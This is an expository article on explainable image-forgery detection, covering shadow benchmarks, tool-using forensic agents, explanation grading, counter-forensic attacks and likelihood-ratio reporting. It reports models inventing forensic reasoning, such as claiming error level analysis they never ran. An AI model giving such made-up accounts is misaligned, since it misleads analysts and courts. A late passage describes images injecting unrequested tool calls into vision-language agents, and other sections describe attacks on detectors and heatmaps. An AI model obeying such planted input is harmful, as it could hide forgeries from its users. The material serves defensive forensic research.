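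Without such help, models tend to fall back on stock phrases. Tan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote phrases such as "ELA analysis reveals" when it had no tool to run error level analysis (ELA), which examines JPEG compression. Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, found that existing systems often blamed lighting or colour when the defect was in the geometry or texture.

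### Testing one visible cue

Shadows are a fairer test of language models than sensor noise because they are visible to the models. ShadowBench, which Morita and colleagues published in October 2026, is much less demanding than the wedge test because it only requires a model to identify the direction in which a shadow should fall.

Each scene starts from two photographs of the same place, one with an object and one without. The ratio of their brightness at each pixel isolates the object's shadow. Morita and colleagues assembled three versions on the same background: the object with its correct shadow, the object without a shadow, and the object and shadow mirrored together, so that the shadow conflicts with the light in the rest of the scene. Mirroring turned the shadow by a median of 153°, so the conflict is usually large. Three annotators rejected faulty scenes, which left 458 of 2,715.

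The team tested 19 open models, with 2 to 78 billion parameters, and two proprietary ones, GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-pro. Three students provided a human baseline on 80 scenes per task. In the table, each score is the average accuracy over the possible answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than guessing:

| | Read a visible shadow's direction (3 choices) | Infer a removed shadow's direction (3 choices) | Judge one shadow (yes or no) | Pick the correct shadow of two |
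|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 86.8% | 42.0% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 46.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 88.6% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| Humans | 93.2% | 85.7% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |

The models can detect a shadow and describe where it points. When they had to choose only between left and right, Gemini-3.1-pro scored 92.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 88.1 percent. But they mostly fail to infer from the rest of the scene where the shadow should be, which they would need to do to use it as evidence of forgery.

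Many answers barely depended on the picture. With the shadow removed, 14 of the 19 open models gave the same direction for at least 80 percent of scenes. In the single-picture test, most models nearly always accepted the shadow, while Gemini and some of the Gemma models usually rejected it. To separate such fixed answers from the ability to tell the shadows apart, Morita and colleagues showed each pair of pictures twice, with the sides swapped. GPT-5 was right both times for 17 percent of pairs and, by the same figures, wrong both times for about 9 percent. For the remaining three-quarters, it chose the same side both times, regardless of which shadow was there. Gemini-3.1-pro was right both times for 45.5 percent, so it used some information from the scene.

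The models failed specifically on shadow direction. When choosing between a correct shadow and no shadow, the open models averaged 80 percent. They could tell that an object on the ground should have a shadow, though some may have just picked the more complete picture. Mirroring also reverses the shading on the object, so the team made a second set of wrong shadows without changing the object. Only 98 of these 1,374 edits were free of visible flaws, and on those the models scored 52.3 percent, about the same as on the mirrored set.

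Asking the models to reason in writing before answering didn't help. Across the open models, it raised the average score by 0.4 points for inferring the direction and lowered it by 1.0 for choosing between two shadows. A model can therefore write a paragraph about light sources and angles and still give an answer no better than a guess.

Supplying the missing knowledge from outside did help. The vision-language model wrote an instruction to add a shadow, the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext drew it, and the vision-language model read its direction. With the drawn shadow, the open models' average rose from 35.6 to 58.9 percent for inferring the direction and from 51.4 to 73.5 percent for choosing between the two pictures. However, the drawn shadow is still a guess about the scene rather than a measurement.

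Morita and colleagues queried the proprietary models in June 2026, so later models may do better. A usable shadow test would also require much finer readings than this benchmark does. In a preliminary trial, the best model placed a visible shadow's direction on a clock face to within one hour, or 30°, only 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Forensic maps as extra pictures

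If the encoder misses noise and compression traces, a program can compute them and show them to the model as a picture. *ForgeryVCR* (2026) describes a system that works this way:

1. The model looks at the photograph. If it finds the evidence unclear, it requests one of three maps.
2. A program calculates the map. Error level analysis shows areas whose compression history differs from the rest. Noiseprint++, a trained network, brings out the traces that a camera model's processing leaves in the noise. The third map is the Fourier spectrum.
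3. The program adjusts the map's colours to make it easier for the encoder to interpret and returns it to the model as a new image.
4. The model can request another map, or zoom in on a suspicious area, which it receives as a crop of the original pixels without resizing.
5. The model gives its verdict and draws a box around the forged area, and a segmentation program turns the box into an exact outline.

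The developers trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to do this. They first checked which maps were useful for which pictures by testing whether a version of the model that received the map did better than one that didn't. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Using a tool earned a reward only if the model then classified a genuine picture correctly or located a forgery well.

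One experiment bears directly on written explanations. The developers trained versions with and without the maps, and with and without written reasoning, and compared their accuracy on eight test collections:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No maps, no written reasoning | 75.6% |
| Written reasoning only | 72.2% |
| Maps and written reasoning | 77.1% |
| Maps only | 82.6% |

The model did worse when it had to write out its reasoning, with or without the maps. The developers suggest that words lose the fine detail in the maps and that the model then relies on its own inaccurate description. A second model graded the written reasoning for all 25,588 test pictures and flagged 9,881 texts (39 percent) for invented content. On those 9,881 pictures, the version that wrote out its reasoning was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the version that did not.

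The better version therefore produces maps and a box, but no written explanation. An analyst can examine the maps, but a judge would still need someone to interpret them.

### Rewarding each piece of evidence

Tan and colleagues kept the written explanations and tried to make them accurate. Their system, ATAR, has 22 tools that look for compression traces, sensor noise, frequency patterns, structural inconsistencies, copied areas, signs of AI generation, and anything a foundation model's features mark as unusual. On each turn, the model writes some brief reasoning and then crops an area, calls a tool or gives its final answer. In one example, it crops the image to a suspicious tiger, runs two JPEG tests on the whole picture, and concludes that someone pasted the tiger in.

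To find out which tools suit which forgeries, Tan and colleagues ran all 22 on each forged training picture and on its untouched original. They measured how well each tool's map matched the forged area in both pictures, then subtracted the original's score from the forgery's. For example, if a map scores an AUC of 0.85 on the forgery and 0.80 on the original, because the pasted object has a busy texture that the tool would mark anyway, the tool's contribution is 0.05.

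A large model then produced about 41,000 example examinations, each running over several turns. One copy of the model, the student, investigated the picture without knowing the answer. Another copy, the teacher, knew the answer, gave hints, and revealed where the forgery was if the student kept failing. The examples resemble investigations, but a teacher that knew the answer guided some of them.

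Reinforcement learning came next. At first, the training program often replaced the model's poor tool choices with better ones without indicating the change to the model, but it gradually stopped doing so. The verdict and the location of the forgery each counted for 35 percent of the reward, the quality of the reasoning for 25 percent and the format for 5 percent. For forgeries without a visible flaw, the reasoning score depended on whether the model had used one of the three best tools for the picture, whether its description matched the tool's map, and whether its conclusion fitted the evidence it had collected. A fixed rule scored the first of these, and a large model scored the other two.

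Tan and colleagues tested ATAR on six collections that were not in its training data and measured its image-level F1, the harmonic mean of the share of forgeries a system catches and the share of its flags that are correct. If half the pictures are forged, a system that flags everything scores 66.7 percent. ATAR averaged an F1 of 78.5 percent and an accuracy of 74.6 percent. TruFor, a conventional detector, had an F1 of 72.9 percent, FakeShield 66.7 percent, and the model ATAR was built from 29.0 percent.

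They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of ATAR | Image-level F1 | Tool choices among the three best for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| No forensic tools | 75.1% | – |
| Tool chosen at random | 72.6% | 4.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 41.8% |
| No reward for quality of reasoning | 77.9% | 70.4% |

The full system chooses its tools partly according to the picture. For example, it uses compression tools less on a collection of uncompressed files, where there is little for them to detect. But the version without tools is only 3.4 points behind, so the model can often reach the right verdict from the photograph alone. The tools help more with locating the forgery, raising the pixel-level F1 from 47.6 to 56.4 percent. When ATAR cites a compression map, its verdict may or may not have depended on that map.

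A separate test on 200 pictures from the same six collections measured how often explanations contained invented reasoning. A judge model received each picture, its true label, the explanation and the maps from ATAR's tools, and marked any explanation with at least one fabricated claim. ATAR's overall rate was 11.5 percent. Among the forgeries each system had correctly flagged, the rate was 7.2 percent for ATAR, 29.2 percent for FakeShield and 34.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the reward for reasoning, ATAR's rate on correctly flagged forgeries tripled to 21.6 percent while its F1 hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

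The 7.2 percent figure covers at most 14 invented explanations, since there were only 200 pictures. Three people checked 50 samples, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.74 to 0.86. A bigger concern is that the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also wrote the training examples and graded the reasoning during reinforcement learning. If Qwen3-VL-235B tends to misread a kind of map, ATAR could have learned the same misreading and still been rated correct.

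*ClueAegis* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ties each verdict to one named cue. The model first chooses one of 12 "skills", such as checking the shadows, the lettering or the frequency spectrum, and then examines the picture with that skill's tools. It reached 99.0 percent accuracy on the team's own test, and 99.7 percent on pictures in the shadow category.

Shadows probably didn't produce that second figure. CNNSpot, an ordinary classifier with no separate check for shadows, reached 93.0 percent on the same category, so the pictures must differ in other ways. Qwen3-VL-235B also assigned the categories, by judging which skills exposed each fake. ShadowBench didn't include that model, but smaller versions of Qwen3-VL scored 50.0 to 52.5 percent at picking the correct shadow. ClueAegis's reward covers the verdict, the choice of skill and the format, so describing the evidence correctly doesn't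 increase it.

### Maps without units

ATAR's tools and the three forensic tools in *ForgeryVCR* return coloured maps. If a noise map shows a bright patch over one soldier's jacket in the hostage photograph, the model can report the patch, but the map includes no measured strength and no reference value from genuine photographs. Even an untouched picture's map will have a bright area if the program stretches every map to fill the whole range of colours.

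Tan and colleagues measured how each tool performed on the training pictures, but that measurement needs the untouched original, which an analyst doesn't normally have. For a new picture, the analyst has only the map. They observed that after a poor choice of tool, the model mistakes irrelevant highlights for evidence and gives wrong verdicts with high confidence. This is why a random tool was worse than none. In *ForgeryVCR*, calling every tool in arbitrary order gave 75.5 percent accuracy, no better than using no tools.

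A tool could return numbers instead. For example, it might report (with invented figures): "The noise in this area is 0.4 times as strong as in areas of similar brightness. In 2,000 unedited photographs, 1 percent of comparable areas had a ratio below 0.5." The model would only have to copy this finding, and a program could check the copy character by character. The model would still have to use judgment to choose the tool and the area. If it tried 22 tools on many areas, some 1-in-100 results would turn up by chance, so the report would have to state how many tools and areas the model had tried.

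### Grading the written explanation

The oldest way to grade an explanation is to compare it with a reference text. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares meanings. Such scores can be high even when the explanation is wrong. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition, gives an example in which one explanation uses nearly the same evidence as the reference but attaches it to the wrong object. The sentences "The shadow under the car points the wrong way" and "The shadow under the bench points the wrong way" are similar, but one may be true while the other is false.

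EvidenceScore, introduced in *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. A small language model lists the evidence claims in the explanation and in the reference, then checks each list against the other text. If an explanation makes three claims and the reference supports one, precision is 0.33. If the reference makes four claims and the explanation covers one, recall is 0.25. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.29. EntityScore does the same for the objects and areas named.

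The best model that Narang and colleagues trained had an EvidenceScore of 0.37 on pictures from familiar generators and 0.22 on those from unfamiliar ones. Its BERTScore fell only from 0.70 to 0.65, so its text still resembled the reference even though much less of the evidence matched. A perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because when five people explained the same ten pictures, their explanations agreed with one another at only 0.44.

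EvidenceScore compares an explanation with a reference text and does not use the picture. For most pictures, a model wrote the reference with access to the original photograph and the edit instruction. The references mostly describe visible defects, such as impossible boundaries or inconsistent reflections. An explanation that correctly reported a spectral peak at 8 pixels would probably match nothing in the reference and lose points.

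A model judge can check an explanation against the image. Kuckreja and colleagues started from explanations written by people and had a model produce deliberately worse versions at several levels of quality. They then trained a judge to rate explanations from 1 to 5 and to choose the better of two. On pairs that people had also compared, the judge made the same choice 98.9 percent of the time, but the test included only pairs on which both annotators agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. The judge is also a vision-language model, with the same kind of encoder as the models it grades. It can detect that a supposedly distorted tyre is round, but it has little basis for rejecting an invented claim about sensor noise.

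Human raters have the same difficulty with noise, because a residual looks like static to them too. They also like detail. In Narang and colleagues' study, raters preferred the model-written explanations 62 percent of the time and the human-written ones 30 percent, and the model-written explanations had their largest advantages in specificity and completeness. Specific claims are useful if they are true, but raters who can't check a claim may reward it for being specific.

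Some evaluations also leave out explanations of wrong verdicts, where a bad explanation does the most harm. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes an entry that uses one model to explain fake pictures and another to explain real ones. Its internal test graded only explanations that came with a correct verdict, to keep detection errors out of the score. That is reasonable for comparing explanation models. But the verdict determines which model is used, so a genuine photograph judged fake goes to the model that explains fakes, which will presumably list defects in it. The test doesn't measure how convincing that list would be.

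### Swapping the tool's output

None of these grades shows whether the evidence in the text produced the verdict. The intervention tests for learned detectors can test this for tool-using models too. They should be easier to run here because the map is a separate file, so an experimenter can replace it without changing the photograph.

Suppose that a model examines the hostage photograph, receives a noise map with a bright patch over the left soldier, and reports that someone inserted that soldier. The experimenter runs the model again with the patch moved to the right soldier, and once more with a map that has no patch:

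- If the text and the verdict both change to match, the model is using the map.
- If the text describes the new patch but the model still names the left soldier as the insert, it got its answer elsewhere and the map only supplied material for the paragraph.
- If the text still describes a patch on the left, the model is writing what it expects to see.

If removing a patch from the map removes the only evidence, the right response may be to give no verdict, and some agents can pass such cases to a person. The experimenter should also pair genuine photographs with a forged picture's map to measure how often a misleading map leads to a false accusation. A model that faithfully follows every map will do badly on this test, so the tools that produce the maps also need known error rates.

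Morita and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment on their borrowed shadows. When they replaced the editor's shadow with one pointing in a random direction, the models' answers matched the true direction 30.7 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The answers matched 67.9 percent of the time with a shadow in the true direction and 65.0 percent with the editor's own shadow. The answers followed the supplied shadow, which is good evidence that the models were using it.

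ATAR's score fell when random tools gave it useless maps, which also suggests that the model uses the maps it is given. But this result is an average over thousands of pictures, so an analyst would have to repeat the test on the picture in dispute, as with the test that erased spectral peaks.

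## Can an attacker forge or remove the evidence?

An attacker can't normally reach the forensic map, but can alter the photograph before anyone examines it. Removing a cue helps a fake pass as genuine, and planting a false one can frame a camera's owner or discredit a real photograph. An attacker may also change a detector's explanation without changing its verdict. For example, if a detector correctly flags a picture but its heatmap highlights an empty patch of sky, a judge may think the detector malfunctioned.

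### Planting a camera's fingerprint

An attacker can add a sensor's pattern to a picture that the sensor did not take, so a high PCE does not prove origin. Researchers have known this since at least 2011. In the fingerprint-copy attack, someone estimates a camera's fingerprint from pictures its owner has posted online, much as an analyst would, and adds it to a picture from elsewhere. Geradts did this to 100 simulated pictures, and their average PCE against the victim's camera rose from about 0 to the usual threshold of 60, with no visible change.

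An analyst who reported such a match would have identified a real signal and measured it correctly. The explanation would even be faithful, since removing the signal would reverse the verdict. The analyst's mistake would be to infer from the pattern that the camera took the image.

The attacker's copy of the fingerprint is imperfect, though, and this gives the owner a defence that Goljan, Fridrich and Chen call the triangle test in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*. The attacker makes the copy by averaging the noise residuals of a limited number of stolen pictures, so it keeps a weak remnant of each picture's random noise and scene detail. A new photograph from the same camera would have the fingerprint but none of these remnants. A forgery does contain them, so it correlates with the stolen pictures more strongly than a shared sensor can explain.

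Suppose, in a simplified model with invented figures, that the residuals of the forgery and of each of the owner's pictures correlate with the true fingerprint at 0.10. If they share only the fingerprint, the forgery should correlate with any one of the owner's pictures at about 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. But if the attacker averaged 20 stolen pictures, the forgery also contains a twentieth of each picture's other noise, which adds about 0.99 / 20 = 0.05. The forgery then correlates with each of them at about 0.06, six times the expected value.

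To calculate the expected value in a real case, the owner takes new pictures, which the attacker can't have used, and estimates a clean fingerprint from them. The analyst then computes

expected correlation = (candidate picture with fingerprint) × (questioned picture with fingerprint) × μ / q²,

where each bracket is a correlation, μ allows for how the two scenes' brightness and texture overlap, and q is the quality of the clean fingerprint on a scale up to 1. These two correlations and the one between the pictures themselves form the triangle.

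Goljan and colleagues forged six pictures to look as if they came from a Canon G2. They used 669 of the camera's other photographs to find out how far innocent pictures stray from the expected value. The table gives the share of stolen pictures that the test identified, at a threshold that wrongly marks one innocent picture in 1,000:

| Pictures behind the copied fingerprint | Average for the six forgeries | Worst forgery |
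|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 91% | 60% |
| 100 | 47% | 20% |

The decline fits the simplified model, in which the excess correlation falls from 0.05 with 20 pictures to 0.01 with 100. The worst results came from a photograph whose overexposed sky holds no fingerprint.

Pooling the evidence recovers much of the loss. For one forgery based on 100 pictures, testing pictures separately identified 48 percent of the stolen ones. When Goljan and colleagues pooled the results for 40 candidate pictures, about half of them stolen, they detected the forgery 99 percent of the time. *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) treats correlations above and below the expected value differently, since only an excess suggests copying. This improved the pooled test most in the hardest cases, with many stolen pictures and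 a small forgery.

If the owner has no access to the stolen pictures, an analyst can still compare two or more forgeries that carry the same planted fingerprint with each other, because they share remnants of those pictures. This worked for 82 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the forgery, when the fingerprint came from 20 pictures, and for 40 to 85 percent when it came from 100.

An opposing expert can check the resulting explanation picture by picture. It might read (with invented figures): "The noise in the questioned picture correlates at 0.060 with a photograph that the owner posted in May. A shared sensor accounts for 0.010 of that. Among 600 of the owner's photographs that never went online, the largest excess over the shared-sensor value was 0.004."

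### Setting the threshold from a reference group

Geradts's toolkit for examiners, published in November 2026, uses a simpler version of the test. It compares the questioned picture with every pair of pictures from the suspected source, multiplies the three correlations among them, and keeps the largest product, T. It then compares T with the values for a reference group of pictures known to be unrelated:

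z = (T − median of the group) / (1.4826 × median distance from that median).

The factor 1.4826 makes z equivalent to a number of standard deviations if the values follow a bell curve.

In the 100 simulated trials, forgeries had an average z of 51.7 and innocent pictures 0.9, and the AUC was 0.999. A threshold of 3 wrongly flagged 13 of the 100 innocent pictures, one of which reached 16.1, although a bell curve would exceed 3 only about once in 740 cases. At a threshold of 6.9, the test caught every forgery and wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent pictures. At 10.2, it caught 99 percent and wrongly flagged 1 percent. Geradts concludes that the threshold must come from the reference group, since a false finding of forgery can do as much damage as a missed one. The trials' reference groups had only 20 pictures, too few to show where the top 5 percent begins, so casework would need larger ones.

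Geradts warns that these thresholds don't carry over to real cases. The simulated sensors had 128 by 128 pixels and recorded smooth scenes, and their images lacked the traces that demosaicing and compression leave. The sensors' fingerprints were also much stronger than real ones, with a typical deviation of 3 percent instead of about half a percent.

The test is also limited because its innocent pictures came from other cameras, so an ordinary PCE test would already have ruled them out. It is harder to tell whether a picture with a high PCE is a forgery or a genuine photograph from the owner's camera. Genuine photographs also correlate with the owner's other pictures, and this version of the test doesn't subtract the correlation caused by the shared sensor. An examiner should therefore include genuine photographs from the same camera in the reference group.

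Newer attacks may also leave less evidence. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) mentions variants of the copy attack that the triangle test reportedly exposes less often. Geradts says that neural networks can now transfer one camera's traces to another picture without calculating an explicit fingerprint. The triangle test depends on a link to particular stolen pictures, which this method weakens. Geradts calls for a detector of such transfers that is equally easy to explain in court, and describes this as an open problem.

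An attacker can plant decoder traces as well as fingerprints. For example, someone could add these traces to an embarrassing photograph to help dismiss it as AI-generated.

### Removing a cue

Spectral evidence is the easiest to lose, since even ordinary sharing on social networks weakens it. An attacker can also erase it deliberately, but an analyst who examines the whole spectrum may notice the gaps this leaves.

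A sensor fingerprint is harder to remove from a large file because it is spread over millions of pixels. Goljan and colleagues consider it difficult to suppress and expect heavy processing to leave its own artefacts. Geradts's toolkit nevertheless includes a removal function, which has legitimate uses such as protecting a photographer's anonymity.

Lighting evidence survives best, because filtering and compression don't correct inconsistent shadows. A forger has to redraw part of the scene to make its shadows consistent with all the others, though editing software increasingly does this.

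A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. On untouched files, the detector that measures only decoder peaks found no peaks in about 24 percent of the fakes and 95 percent of the genuine photographs, so the absence of peaks slightly favoured "genuine". After the erasure, it found none in about 87 percent of the fakes, so a lack of peaks barely distinguished the two groups.

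An analyst rarely knows whether someone has erased a trace, so the correct finding is usually "inconclusive". That finding also needs a measurement to support it, as in this example with invented figures: "We found no decoder peaks. The file is 800 pixels wide and shows signs of two JPEG saves. We treated 500 generated pictures the same way and found peaks in only 4 percent of them. We therefore cannot determine whether a generator made this picture." If 98 percent of those pictures had shown peaks, the absence of peaks would be some evidence that no generator made this one, though an attacker could still have erased them.

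Attempts to hide traces also affect the scores of genuine pictures. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) describes a detector whose AUC stayed at 1.00 on a small test set after every alteration tried. Its accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 still fell, most of all after "regraining", which gives a picture fresh grain. Raising the threshold to about 0.86 restored nearly all the accuracy, and the detector then wrongly flagged 2 of 118 regrained genuine pictures and caught all 122 fakes. But the developers chose that threshold after seeing how the altered pictures scored, and an analyst with one disputed picture may not know what someone has done to it.

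### Changing the heatmap

Many heatmaps are vulnerable in a way that direct measurements are not, because they show what the detector is sensitive to rather than a property of the picture. The simplest kind, a gradient map, marks the pixels where a slight change would most alter the detector's score.

Suppose a detector's score is the larger of two pixel values. If the values are 1.01 and 1.00, the score is 1.01, and the first pixel receives all the importance because a tiny change in the second would not affect the score. If the values are 1.00 and 1.01, the score is the same, but the second pixel receives all the importance. Changing each pixel by 0.01 therefore moves the entire heatmap without changing the score. Neural networks contain many operations that switch abruptly like this.

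Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly, making changes too small to see. The labels stayed the same, but the maps from three explanation methods now highlighted areas that no person would consider important.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced maps of their choosing. They made the heatmap for a photograph of a dog match that of a cat, and made another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 pictures each. The classification never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about a thousandth.

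They explain the weakness geometrically. Pictures that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For smooth networks, they prove that the change in a gradient map can't exceed the distance moved along the surface multiplied by its greatest curvature.

This suggests defending the map by calculating it from a smoothed copy of the network. In the two-pixel example, we can replace the larger of a and b with log(eᵃ + eᵇ). The importance then splits 50.2 to 49.8 percent in one case and 49.8 to 50.2 in the other, so the map hardly changes. Smoothing recovered the original maps in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but this is considerably harder.

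These experiments used general image classifiers, as did *eXIAA* (2025), which aims to change the explanation as much as possible while barely changing the class probabilities. *JECA^2* (Qian, 2026) attacked SIDA, a forensic system that explains its verdicts in writing. Part of the attack steers a heatmap away from the forged area, but the attack also aims to change the verdict.

An attack that changes a detector's verdict can also leave the explanation map blank. Kuturin and colleagues tested RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and combines the resulting scores. RISE marked something in only five of 200 edited photographs, partly because the detector had called most of them real. A reviewer who saw a blank map would have no hint that anything was wrong.

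*XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2024) proposes using explanation maps to spot pictures that someone has altered to fool a detector. This can help against an attacker who ignores the map, but Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that a more careful attacker could control the map too.

A shadow wedge or a peak ratio doesn't have this weakness, because its calculation doesn't use a network's gradient. An attacker has to change the shadow or the pattern itself to change the result. The fingerprint-copy attack changes the pattern, so measured evidence still needs its own tests for forgery.

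### Changing the written explanation

Qian points out that an attack on the picture alone may turn a model's verdict to "real" while its written explanation still mentions signs of manipulation. A reviewer who notices the contradiction can ask for a closer examination. Qian therefore designed an attack that targets both the verdict and the explanation. Under this attack, SIDA usually gave a wrong verdict and an explanation that supported it.

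Qian's attack used full access to the model, and its complete version also altered the system's internal instructions, which an outsider who only uploads a picture couldn't do. An automatic measure, not human readers, judged whether the verdict and text agreed. The result is a reason not to treat agreement between the two as proof that either is right, but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary forger could do.

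An attacker may need much less access if a detector uses a public image encoder. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed with access only to the encoder CLIP, not to the detectors built on it or its variants. Six such detectors caught between 62 and 99 percent of the fakes in their usual tests, but none caught more than 38 percent after the attack. Models that write explanations gave reasons why the fakes were authentic. Several of these detectors were built on foundation models for their robustness, so a detector that withstands ordinary compression may still fail under a deliberate attack.

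Models that choose forensic tools have a further weakness, because they read the disputed picture before deciding what to do. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) shows that a picture can make a vision-language model issue tool calls its user never requested. The attack succeeded in more than 47 percent of attempts against GPT-5.5 and more than 82 percent against an open model. The tests didn't involve forensic systems, but the same weakness could let a forged picture steer a model away from the tool that would expose it. As a simple precaution, an ordinary program can run a fixed set of tools on every picture, whatever the model requests, and include all the results in the report.

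Even a model that uses its tools well can reach the wrong conclusion. Tan and colleagues designed ATAR to drop any hypothesis that its tools refute. If an attack produced the tool's reading, such a model could describe a planted trace accurately and reject the true hypothesis because of it.

### Are several cues harder to defeat?

In principle, defeating several cues is harder than defeating one, but how much harder depends on how independently the cues fail. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of defeating each of three cues and the cues fail independently, the chance of defeating all three is 12.5 percent. If one operation defeats all three, the chance remains 50 percent.

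Goljan and colleagues offer some support for this argument. Someone who plants a fingerprint must also avoid JPEG settings that the owner's camera doesn't use, signs of double compression, and demosaicing traces from another camera model. Correcting one of these can introduce a new inconsistency. They conclude that planting a fingerprint without leaving a trace is significantly harder than people had thought, but in their tests they assumed the attacker had handled these other traces well.

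Sensor and spectral evidence are not fully independent, however, because shrinking a picture weakens both. Photographing a generated picture on a screen defeats the sensor test and probably also disturbs the spectral peaks left by the decoder, because the camera resamples the image. Lighting tests fail for different reasons. In a photograph of a flat screen, straight lines stay straight and lines that met at a point still do, so inconsistent shadows remain inconsistent. Adding a shadow test to a spectral test should therefore make forgery harder than adding a second spectral test would.

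Learned detectors can share a weakness even if they look for different things. The six detectors that Li, Peng and colleagues attacked had different designs and purposes, but all depended on similar encoders. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) combines seven detectors into one system, and the only two that detect face manipulation, Effort and Forensics Adapter, are among those six. Agreement between these two would add little assurance against that attack.

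Combining detectors also multiplies false alarms. Seven independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine pictures would together flag 30 percent. Li, Bongini and colleagues found a much worse result on 100 manipulated and 100 genuine pictures from sources that the detectors hadn't seen. Their simplest method averaged the scores within each type of manipulation and flagged a picture if any detector passed its threshold. They compared this with systems in which language models first decide which detectors suit the picture, then weigh the conflicting results:

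| Method | Manipulated pictures caught | Genuine pictures cleared | Manipulated pictures credited to a suitable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the scores | 100 | 7 | 61 |
| Language models, GPT-4o throughout | 99 | 28 | 63 |
| Language models, Gemma 4 throughout | 95 | 47 | 74 |
| Gemma 4, with GPT-5 as final judge | 86 | 82 | 72 |

Most of the false alarms came from detectors used outside their speciality, such as a face detector applied to a picture without a face. A stronger judge helped mainly by ignoring these false alarms. But even with GPT-5, 14 of the 86 correct verdicts relied on a detector that wasn't designed for the manipulation in question. In those cases the evidence given for the verdict was wrong, and a confident written explanation could hide that error.

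Neither Goljan and colleagues nor Li, Bongini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could defeat sensor, spectral and lighting evidence in the same picture. The case for combining these physical cues is reasonable, but it rests more on their failing in different ways than on measured resistance to attack.

### Does a detailed explanation teach forgers what to fix?

An explanation that gives the 8-pixel interval and the strength of a peak lets an opposing expert check the finding, but it also shows a forger what to remove and how far to reduce it. A forger learns much less from a bare score of 97 percent.

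There is evidence that attackers do better when they know how a check works. *SPRINT* (2025), which presents a way to identify the generator behind a picture, notes that earlier generator fingerprints are extremely brittle against such attackers. SPRINT keeps part of its check secret, which held the success rates of both removal and forgery to 1 percent or less. It identified the right one of 12 generators for 99.2 percent of unaltered pictures.

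Secrecy makes explanation harder, because a second analyst can't repeat a measurement without knowing what it was. A partial solution is to publish the method and its error rates, withhold only the secret values, and give those to the opposing expert under a court order. This would suit a laboratory better than a public website, where nobody could check an individual verdict.

Geradts argues for openness and published the fingerprint-copy attack together with its detector. The attack had been in the scientific literature for fifteen years, so hiding the code would not have stopped a determined forger and would only have kept examiners from testing how easily it could fool their procedures. Geradts left out tools for collecting a victim's pictures and any refinement meant to evade the triangle test.

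The risk also depends on how people use the system. A public tool that returns exact measurements for unlimited uploads lets a forger alter a picture, check the result and try again until the peak disappears. To reduce this risk, the tool could report results in broad categories and limit repeated uploads of similar pictures. A court report carries less risk because the accused can't use it to alter a file that the police already hold, though it may teach future forgers something.

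## How strongly may a report state what a measurement shows?

A court report can give a correct measurement and still overstate what it proves, usually by confusing how often genuine photographs give such a measurement with how likely the disputed picture is to be genuine. Suppose only 1 percent of genuine photographs have a spectral peak as strong as the one in the disputed picture. The probability that the picture is fake also depends on what share of fakes have such a peak and how common fakes are among the pictures in question, so it need not be 99 percent.

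### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a measurement is under one account of an image than under a rival account:

LR = P(measurement if account A is true) / P(measurement if account B is true).

A detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent is 90 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine picture, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. A ratio above 1 supports the account that the picture is fake, a ratio below 1 supports the account that it is genuine, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

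Turning the ratio into a probability requires the odds before the measurement:

odds after = odds before × LR.

If 1 percent of 10,000 pictures are fake, the detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine pictures. Only 90 of the 189 flagged pictures, or about 48 percent, are fake. A flag raises the odds that a picture is fake from 1:99 to 90:99. If half the pictures were fake, 98.9 percent of the flagged pictures would be fake.

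An analyst can measure the ratio of 90 in a laboratory but rarely knows the odds before the measurement. In a trial, they depend on witnesses, motives and who had access to the file, which the judge or jury has to weigh. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, an association of forensic laboratories, therefore tells examiners to report the probability of their findings under at least two competing accounts, not the probability of the accounts themselves. Its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) includes an example of a scale for putting the ratio into words:

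| Likelihood ratio | Support for one account over the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

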